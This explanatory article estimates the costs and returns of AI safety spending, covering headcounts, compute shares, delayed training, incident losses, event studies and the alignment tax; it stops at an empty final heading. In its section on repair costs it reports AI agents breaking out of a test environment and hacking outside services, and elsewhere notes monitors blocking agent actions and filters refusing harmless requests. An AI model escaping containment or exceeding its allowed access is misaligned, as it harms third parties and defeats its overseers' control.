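# Return on investment of AI safety spending

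## What AI firms spend on safety

Return on investment is usually measured as the benefit minus the cost, divided by the cost. A firm that spends $1 million on a machine and gains $1.3 million from it has earned a 30% return. Firms that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face the same calculation when they decide how much to spend on keeping their systems from doing harm, but both the benefit and the cost are hard to measure. Much of the benefit consists of accidents that never happen, and some of it goes to people outside the firm. A large part of the cost is staff time, which isn't invoiced.

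An AI laboratory has a limited number of skilled researchers and chips, and limited time before a rival releases something better. An engineer building a monitor for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) could instead be making the next model cheaper to run. The opportunity cost of safety work is the value of what those people, chips and weeks would have produced elsewhere, and it can be far larger than the wage bill.

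### The terms of the decision

- Safety spending is the staff, computing power, money and accepted delay that a firm devotes to reducing harm from its AI systems. Three extra weeks of testing before a launch count, even if the firm hires nobody to do it.
- Safety research is the part of safety spending that seeks new knowledge or methods. Inventing a better detector for deceptive answers is research; running last year's detector is not.
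- Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its cost, summed over events. A 2% chance each year of a $500 million data breach is an expected loss of $10 million a year.
- The private return is what safety spending yields to the firm that pays for it, such as a lawsuit it avoids or a bank that signs a contract because the firm passed a security review.
- The social return is what the spending yields to everyone, the firm included. When a filter stops a fraudster from using a chatbot, the people he would have robbed gain as well.
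- An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. A hospital that loses patient records through a flaw in another company's AI agent bears one.
- A spillover is the part of the benefit of research that goes to rivals and others who did not pay for it. Once a laboratory publishes a method for testing models, its competitors can use it the next morning.

### What counts as safety work

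AI firms count several different activities as safety. One is running safeguards, the filters and monitors that operate while a system is in use, so their cost grows with traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the scale of its own monitoring in September 2026. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and a monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 20,000. A separate system checks the agents' records afterwards and sends human reviewers about 50 high-priority cases a week, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

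Spending on testing is concentrated before each release. Staff and outside evaluators check the finished model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, and the main expense is often the delay to the release. Security work protects a model's weights from theft. These are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model operates. Long-term research includes alignment, which tries to make a system behave as people intend, and interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model. This research may take years to produce useful results, and some of it never will.

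Firms have to choose what to count as safety spending, because much of the work also serves other purposes. Anthropic would guard its weights even if it had no worries about misuse, because the weights are what it sells. Tests that catch dangerous answers also catch answers that would merely annoy a customer, and training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and more useful. One firm may count the whole cost of such work as safety spending, another half of it, and a third none, and each can defend its choice. A company with a separate safety department can report a figure, while one that spreads the work across its product teams has to estimate it.

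Companies also have incentives to define safety spending broadly or narrowly. A company that relies on its reputation for care to attract staff and customers benefits from a broad definition, but it may prefer a narrow one when dealing with investors who fear that it will give up growth.

### Staff, computing power and publications

In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading laboratories how many people they had working on safety, but they declined to answer. For her column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson 2026), she used Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees, according to the version of the column in Mint.

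Glass.ai's method both overcounts and undercounts safety staff. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. But public profiles are patchy, so the search surely missed people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, and again offered no figures; xAI did not reply. Anthropic objected that it embeds safety in all its key teams and that Glass.ai's count of 119 people "materially understates" the number whose daily job is reducing risk. The objection is reasonable, but Glass.ai would have had to miss about two out of every three safety staff for them to make up even a tenth of the workforce at the four firms.

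Safety spending looks different when measured in computing power, or compute, partly because AI research uses so much of it. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates the sample to 13–20 July and lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation among the work counted as safety. In the research that AI agents carried out, the safety share was about 12%.

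Anthropic calls these numbers conservative, and its counting rule does lower the safety share, since the company counted jobs that advanced safety and capability equally as capability, according to The Indian Express. Compute also understates work that needs expert judgement more than chips, a point Business Today attributes to Anthropic. A researcher who spends a month thinking about how a model might evade its monitors uses almost no compute. However, one week is a small sample, and a large training run inside or just outside that week would shift the share considerably. The total covers only research and development, so it would exclude a filter that screens customers' requests on the machines that serve them.

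No outsider has yet confirmed the 6%. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and let them monitor such metrics. It also expects the numbers to change if the industry agrees to slow down.

The share is also hard to convert into dollars. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi. Some of this went on serving customers. If, for illustration, half of $7.3 billion went on research and development in the first six months of 2026, six per cent of that research and development spending would be about $220 million, or some $8 million a week.

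OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had moved 5 to 10% of its compute to safety. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's total because it doesn't include the compute OpenAI was already using for safety.

In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised 20% of its computing power for safety research. Within a year the company had dissolved the team and both leaders had left, according to Mint. The promise is evidence of what OpenAI intended in 2023, so it should not be counted as spending.

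Publications are the weakest available measure. In January 2026 a blogger collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The blogger used a language model to classify each title as safety-related or not, then fitted a trend for each firm. The share of safety publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

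Readers soon questioned this measure of safety's share of published papers. The search had missed a separate Anthropic website that carries many of its alignment papers. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers its safety share for reasons unrelated to its chatbots. The most serious problem is that laboratories keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret, so the total amount of research is unknown. A firm could double its spending on capability without publishing more papers, and its safety share would not change.

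### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, was released on 26 October 2026. In it, the company called safety work resource-intensive and the returns unclear. The draft that the press reported on gave no figure for safety spending. This is not very surprising, because companies usually group their costs by function, such as research or sales. Alignment researchers' salaries are therefore counted as research, and the compute for filters is counted as part of the cost of serving customers.

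Anthropic listed safety measures among the risks to its business, warning that they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. It also disclosed that it had recently delayed the early training of a new model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes both passages.

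Companies list almost every conceivable misfortune among their risk factors, because an omission invites lawsuits, so a warning that safety might cost revenue gives investors very little idea of how much. The reported delay is stronger evidence because it is a statement of fact, and a false one in a prospectus carries legal risk. For this reason, even the critical post accepts that Anthropic delayed something.

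thezvi, who went through the filing closely, thinks that Anthropic played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety in order to look like a normal company. If so, the prospectus is a poor guide to the budget, and it errs low. Five weeks later the company addressed the general public, and there the sacrifice came to the front.

### What a delay costs

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff* that the aim was to secure the weights and improve the model's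 alignment. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.

One hundred people is equivalent to about 84% of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at Anthropic in March, but only about 2% of the roughly 5,300 people the company employed in September, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

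If each of 100 people costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads (an assumed figure), the move costs $100 million a year, or about $12 million over six weeks. The firm would have paid most of that anyway, so the true cost is the value of the work they would otherwise have done. The earlier transfers came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, which make models more capable and cheaper to run. Anthropic's revenue was over $6.6 million per employee in the year to September. Valuing the lost work at that rate gives $660 million a year, which is probably too high because existing models would keep bringing in revenue after the engineers moved.

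The delay itself can cost more than either. Suppose a firm expects a new model to add $200 million a week to its income, after running costs, for the 26 weeks until a successor replaces it, but the launch slips by six weeks. For scale, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. The loss depends on what happens to the successor. In the table, a dollar that arrives a year late is worth 10% less.

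| Successor's launch | Weeks on sale | Loss on the delayed model |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its date | 20 | about $1.2 billion |
| Slips by three weeks | 23 | about $620 million |
| Slips by six weeks | 26 | about $60 million |

If the successor arrives on time, the delayed model loses six of its 26 weeks, or $1.2 billion at $200 million a week. If the successor is also delayed six weeks, the model still gets its full 26 weeks, and the firm loses only the use of the money in the meantime.

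The small figure is correct for that one model, but it leaves out the cost of delaying the successor. Suppose that every later model slips by the same six weeks and earns the same $200 million a week. Each then loses about $60 million, and the whole series of losses, discounted to the present, again adds up to roughly $1.2 billion. A manager judged on a single product would therefore count a much smaller loss than the finance department would. The delay is cheap for the whole firm only if something stops it from causing these later losses. For example, the launch might have waited for other reasons anyway, or customers might hold back their purchases and spend the same amount later. If customers go to a rival and stay there, the loss is more than $1.2 billion.

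Chips can add to the cost of delaying a training run. Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts that it cannot cancel, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Machines reserved for a training run cost the same whether or not the run begins. During a six-week delay, the firm recovers some value if it can use them for paying customers or safety research, but if they stand idle, it loses their rent as well as the sales.

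Nobody has published such a sum for the actual delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes his claim that at many points Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". The leading US laboratories are often only a few months apart, he said, so a six-week delay may use up a large part of a lead. That gap is also the main reason firms hesitate to slow down alone.

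Tech Trenches is not persuaded that the delay cost much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement.

That rise is weak evidence, because an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes the same day, which forced funds to buy them, and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The point about the products is stronger, because putting off pre-training doesn't reduce this quarter's sales. The cost comes later, when the new model would have been on the market, and it is smaller if Anthropic makes up the time in later stages of development.

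A clearer case is Mythos, a finished model that Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This case is much closer to the invented example because Anthropic had a product ready and did not sell it. Anthropic did not put a dollar figure on this delay either.

The essay also announced that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The company may extend this period later. Mathur explains that work on safety, security and alignment is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. The delay applies to research, so it need not hold up sales, but it slows progress toward more capable models.

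How much a 14-day wait slows research depends on how much the new model improves on the old one, which researchers can keep using. If the new model would speed up their work by 10%, the wait loses about a day and a half of progress; if by 50%, it loses a week. The higher figure is conceivable. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Tech Trenches, METR thought that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. That gain built up over several models, so a single new model should bring less. Still, the rule delays research more as each new model improves more on the last, and Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work and may go ahead without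 waiting.

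## Estimating the losses that safety work prevents

Safety work earns part of its private return by making losses rarer or smaller. A firm can estimate that part by subtracting its expected annual loss with a new safeguard from its expected annual loss without it. Suppose a firm has a 4% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $500 million. A monitor that cuts the chance to 3% lowers the expected loss from $20 million to $15 million, so it saves $5 million a year on average.

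The cost of an incident can include legal claims and fines, repair and investigation, paused training, blocked or cancelled releases, lost customers and a lower share price. The fall in share price overlaps with the other losses, because investors mark a company down by the amount they expect lawsuits and lost sales to cost it. A firm can use the fall to check the total of the other losses, but adding it to that total would count the same losses twice.

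### Legal claims and fines

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google settled a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after forming a deep attachment to one of the chatbots. They also settled four other cases. The terms were not available when *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) was published, so other firms cannot take a figure from these settlements to estimate their own losses.

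Nine months later Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, and just before the filing Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of its intellectual property, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). The $980 million difference does not measure the cost of unsafe chatbots, because Disney was buying a non-exclusive licence, not the company. Court papers described in Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* also show that the firm was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of the cost of computing power and skilled staff, and Google had hired away its founders in 2024. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" but did not say how much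 damage each had done. The lawsuits surely made things worse, since the company hopes to use the bankruptcy to resolve them, but it would have been in trouble without them because it was losing about $100 million a year.

OpenAI faces a growing number of suits over ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists claims over suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, and reports no judgment or settlement in any of them. Until there are judgments or settlements to go by, a firm has to assume the amounts. If it faces 40 claims and expects to pay an average of $10 million on half of them (all invented figures), its expected payout is $200 million before legal fees. Fines are easier to estimate where a statute sets the amount.

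The largest payment of known size comes from a copyright case, which is unrelated to safety but shows how such a cost appears in a company's accounts. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. It paid $300 million in 2025 and still had $1.2 billion booked as a liability in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Furlong (2025), in *$1.5 Billion Speed Bump*, pointed out that the settlement was less than 1% of investors' valuation of the company at the time.

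### Repair, investigation and paused training

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Its engineers then checked each research workload before letting it resume, and rebuilt many of them behind stronger barriers.

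OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar amount. The only number it gives is for the new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a trained model) that it monitors. At that rate, a firm that spends $500 million a year on monitored inference would pay about $100 million a year for the monitoring.

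Only part of what a firm spends on monitoring after an incident belongs in the cost of the incident. If its agents were becoming more capable, the firm would have needed better monitoring sooner or later, and the incident made it pay for that earlier. The loss should include the extra cost of doing the work early and in a hurry, but not anything the firm counts as safety spending from then on.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks many times and learns from its scores. The company's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Neither company put a dollar figure on its pause.

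OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an assumed price of $3 an hour per processor, a firm would lose roughly $100 million if 100,000 of them stood idle for 14 days. OpenAI probably lost less than this on the same number of chips, because it kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations and could have used some of the chips for those.

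Releasing the model late can cost more than the chips. At the $200 million a week assumed earlier for a voluntary delay, a two-week delay costs $400 million if the successor is still released on schedule. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause delayed a launch at all. OpenAI slowed work on Astra on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the release timing as unclear then, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

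### Blocked and cancelled releases

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. To comply, the company had to switch off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials believed they knew of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

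Anthropic's statement gave no figure for the lost sales, but we can estimate a ceiling from its revenue. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, slightly above the figure first reported and 47% more than in the second quarter. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.5 billion, or $127 million a day, which comes to $2.3 billion over 18 days. Sales were growing so fast that late June must have been well above the quarter's average, so the third quarter's average of $184 million a day gives a safer ceiling of $3.3 billion.

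The true loss was far smaller because Anthropic kept selling all its other models, including those behind Claude Code, its programming tool. Assuming that Fable 5 would have brought in 10% of revenue and that half its users switched to another Claude model, Anthropic lost about $165 million in sales. Its lost profit was smaller, since it did not have to pay to run the model.

Customers had losses too. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Legion, a legal-technology start-up, sued the US government over the ban and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic would count that harm only if it had to compensate Legion or lost it as a customer. Hashim also reports that the White House, again worried about cyberattacks, told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for a general release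 a couple of weeks later. A government can therefore block a firm's release after trouble at a rival, and the firm's own safeguards may do little to prevent this.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. OpenAI gave no money figure for the decision. The loss from shelving the model is the profit it would have earned, minus what its would-be buyers keep spending on the older GPT-6 Astra. The cost of training doesn't count, because OpenAI had already spent that money.

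The safety tests are also not to blame for the whole loss, since they revealed a fault that might have cost more after release. Work that made the model behave well in the first place would have saved the release, and the lost profit is a fair measure of what that work would have been worth.

### Lost customers

Losing a customer costs a firm the yearly profit from that customer multiplied by the number of years they would otherwise have stayed. Using the average profit per customer can mislead when a few customers are very large. Two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. If their shares were equal, losing either one would have cut revenue by more than $500 million a year.

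It is harder to find out why customers leave. After the Fable order, Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign buyers might gradually switch to domestic models. Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers several other explanations, including users' dislike of some Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a possible summer lull. Outsiders can't separate these effects using one quarterly total.

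The firm can get a better estimate from its own records by comparing customers who used the suspended model with similar customers who didn't. If 6% of the first group and 4% of the second cancel within three months, the suspension probably accounts for the difference of two percentage points. The comparison still misses potential customers who decided not to sign up because of the news.

### What a share price can reveal

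An event study estimates what an incident cost a company's shareholders from the movement in its shares. Part of any day's movement comes from the market as a whole, so the method first predicts what the shares would have done without the incident:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it moves with the market. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of stocks' eligibility for indexes, estimates both using data from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. Stopping 30 days before the event keeps early rumours from affecting the estimates. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the days around the event.

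Take a firm worth $1 trillion with an α of zero and a β of 1.5. An incident becomes public on a day when the market falls by 1% and the firm's shares fall by 5%. The model predicts a fall of 1.5%, so the abnormal return is −3.5%, a loss of $35 billion.

That figure is imprecise because shares also move for no visible reason. If this firm's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2.5%, a move of 3.5% or more in either direction happens by chance on about one day in six. A move would have to be at least about 4.9%, or $49 billion, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A $2 billion incident at such a firm would be far too small to detect.

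Researchers reduce the noise by averaging over many events. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) measures returns over three days around each cyber incident, and one of its analyses covers 126 incidents at 48 firms. If the incidents are independent, averaging over 126 of them reduces the noise by a factor of about 11. The main AI laboratories have had nowhere near that many comparable incidents while publicly listed, so cyber incidents are the nearest substitute. They are an imperfect substitute because an AI incident could lead a government to ban the company's main product, which rarely happens after the theft of a customer database.

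*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the method to news about what AI agents can do, rather than to AI accidents. Around one event on 24 February 2026, share prices fell most at companies whose revenue the technology most directly threatened. Trading volume rose almost as much at the comparison firms as at the threatened service vendors (0.70 against 0.73 on a logarithmic scale), so heavy trading after an AI incident is poor evidence of a loss. The paper describes its results as exploratory.

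*Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) points out that even a large abnormal return does not prove that the incident caused it. The company may have published bad results on the same day. An event study also captures only what surprises investors. When US regulators fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, its shares rose because investors had feared worse, according to Furlong. An event study of that day would show a gain. To capture the loss, it would have to include the earlier days when investors learned that a fine was likely.

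Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after all of that summer's incidents (WBUR, *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq*, 2026). With an estimation period like the one above, the first event study of Anthropic would not be possible until late 2027. Early share prices will also be unusual because most existing holders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days, and many may sell when that limit ends. OpenAI has no listed shares.

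An unlisted firm has a price only when it raises money. Anthropic's valuation went from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion at its last private round, and a rise that large hides the effect of any single incident. Some traders did bet on the company's value before the listing. One contract fell 3.7% after the Fable order, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. A fall of 3.7% from $965 billion would be $36 billion, about 11 times the ceiling on sales lost during the ban. The traders may have been pricing in future bans, but the contracts outstanding were worth only $8.6 million, so a few people could have moved the price.

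### Probability from few events

The cost of an incident is easier to estimate than its probability, because a firm can at least check its bills afterwards. The probability is hard to estimate because serious incidents are rare and AI systems change every few months.

A base rate is the number of past events divided by the number of chances for one to occur. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the four firms in Olson's headcount, paused training after incidents with agents in the summer of 2026. Based on 2026 alone, the yearly chance of such a pause is 50%. Counting all four firms since the start of 2023 gives two affected firm-years out of about 16, or 12.5%. The 12.5% estimate includes years when agents could do little damage, while the 50% estimate depends on four firms in a single year. For a firm with highly capable agents, the true figure is probably closer to 50%, unless the controls that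 both firms have since added work well.

Near misses provide more data. For example, Anthropic's reviewers receive about 50 high-priority cases a week, or 2,600 a year. If one in 50,000 of these cases would lead to a $1 billion loss, the firm should expect about 0.05 such losses a year, or one every 19 years. At one in 10,000, it should expect five times as many. Nobody knows the actual fraction, so near misses are better for tracking changes in risk than for measuring its level. Even then, a better detector can make a safer system look more dangerous because it finds more cases.

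Firms ask experts when there is no useful record. FutureSearch published forecasts about Anthropic from before and after the Fable order. The median forecast of its market value 90 days after listing rose only slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, which FutureSearch attributed to SpaceX's successful listing. But the low-end (10th percentile) forecast fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the estimated chance that Anthropic would list by 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. After the government lifted the order, the low-end forecast recovered to about $720 billion.

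A manager who looked only at the median would have concluded that the ban cost nothing. Expected loss depends on the whole range of outcomes, so experts should estimate the bad ones separately. Their record on bad outcomes is hard to check, because testing their skill with 1% risks would take hundreds of forecasts. Fable 5's return and Anthropic's listing both came earlier than FutureSearch's median dates and within its ranges, but two successes are almost no evidence of its skill with such risks.

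Some firms have had no serious incident. They could still have one, but their record sets an upper limit on the probability. If the chance of an event in each trial is p, the chance of none in n independent trials is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound, which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without an event | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
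|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

Five years without an incident are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 45%. To show that the risk is below 1% a year, a firm would need about 300 years without an incident. It can't shorten that period by counting each agent action as a separate trial, because the actions are not independent if every copy of a model has the same flaw and the same monitor misses it. In that case, the number of independent trials may be closer to the number of models the firm has released.

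### A common loss and a rare one

The shortage of data matters most when a rare event accounts for most of the expected loss. For example, a hypothetical firm could suffer either of two events in a year.

| Event | Yearly chance | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9% | $1 billion | $90 million |
| Rare | 1% | $41 billion | $410 million |
| Total | | | $500 million |

The rarer event accounts for 82% of the expected loss, so an average of the firm's past losses will usually be much too low and occasionally far too high. Suppose the finance department uses the past ten years. There is a 90% chance that the rarer event did not happen in that time. In that case the department will typically find about one $1 billion incident and estimate the expected loss at around $100 million a year, a fifth of the true figure. If the rarer event happened once, it alone adds $4.1 billion a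 year to the average, and the estimate is more than eight times the true figure.

Ten clean years don't narrow the range much either. The table of upper bounds shows that the yearly chance of the rare event could still be as high as 26%, which would make its expected loss more than $10 billion. Doubling the 1% chance of the rare event would raise the total expected loss by $410 million, compared with only $90 million for doubling the 9% chance of the common event. The firm should therefore spend most of its effort on estimating the chance of the rare event, even though it has the least data on it. It can pool records with other firms, study comparable disasters in older industries, and ask several experts to estimate the chance of each step that would have to go wrong.

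Insurance premiums normally give firms an outside estimate of their risks. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. For the largest losses, a firm may therefore have no market price to check its own guess against.

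## Estimating the revenue that safety work brings

The rest of the private return comes from extra sales. A model that follows instructions reliably may attract more customers, and a bank may sign a contract because the provider protects its data. A firm can estimate this gain by comparing its expected profit with and without the safety work.

Using revenue instead of profit would exaggerate the gain, because serving customers costs money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express. Part of that presumably paid for training new models, so serving one more customer probably costs less than 55 cents per dollar of sales. If it costs 40 cents, a safeguard that wins a $10 million contract earns the firm $6 million. If the firm has already counted the sales it would lose to a government ban as an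 avoided loss, counting them again as revenue would also exaggerate the gain.

### A model that people prefer

The best-known case of safety work that improved a product is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned to continue text from the internet, so it might respond to a user's question with more questions instead of an answer.

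OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to show the model what people wanted. They first wrote good answers for it to imitate. Then they ranked several of its answers to the same request, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict their rankings by giving each answer a score:

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

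Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Running costs rise roughly with the number of parameters, so OpenAI could offer answers people liked better at a small fraction of the cost. The InstructGPT models also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when the answer had to come from a supplied text. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, though OpenAI also had to pay the contractors.

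ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later in 2022, used a similar method, but most of its sales should not be credited to safety research. During training, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, and a company with no interest in safety would have wanted the same result. A firm should count only the extra profit from the part of the work that it would not have done just to improve the product.

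### The alignment tax

The same training made the models slightly worse at some tasks, including translation and reading comprehension, and OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. Such losses are part of the alignment tax, the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. For reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. If a model's score on a reasoning test falls from 80% to 77%, the tax is three points. If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

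*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with an adjustable alignment setting at 0 and 2.

| Model | Test | Setting at 0 | Setting at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | School mathematics | 57.01% | 54.74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Truthfulness | 54.29% | 61.07% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | School mathematics | 82.22% | 65.50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Truthfulness | 56.37% | 61.05% |

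The paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight, which is fair for Llama, but Qwen's error rate in mathematics nearly doubled, from about 18% to 34%. A company that wanted a truthful help-desk assistant might accept this, but one that wanted help with invoices would buy a different model. The results come from small models, so they are a poor guide to the loss in a frontier model, whose developer can spend far more on removing it.

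Researchers have found several ways to lower the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that trains on shorter chains of reasoning and another that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites evidence that training a model to reason can make it much less safe. A developer that improves a model's reasoning may therefore have to pay for safety training again.

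Refusing harmless requests also loses sales. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The filters raised the share of refused requests in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. A 2026 version cut the refusal rate to 0.05% and needed much less computing power.

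Suppose a firm sells $10 billion of model use a year and spends $4 billion on running the models. At the 2025 rates, refusals would cost it up to $38 million in direct sales, while filtering everything would add $948 million in computing costs. Refusals may cost the firm more than $38 million, because they fall mainly on people such as biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is meant to block. If a few of them stop using the product, the firm loses all the revenue from them, not just the revenue from the refused requests.

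Some safety work deliberately turns customers away, and any profit lost this way counts against the return. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Revenue for that period was $33.24 billion, so this is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Catching all of these customers immediately would cost Anthropic less than that, because it would save the cost of serving them and could sell the capacity to someone else. Some of them also broke commercial terms that may have nothing to do with safety.

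### What buyers would pay

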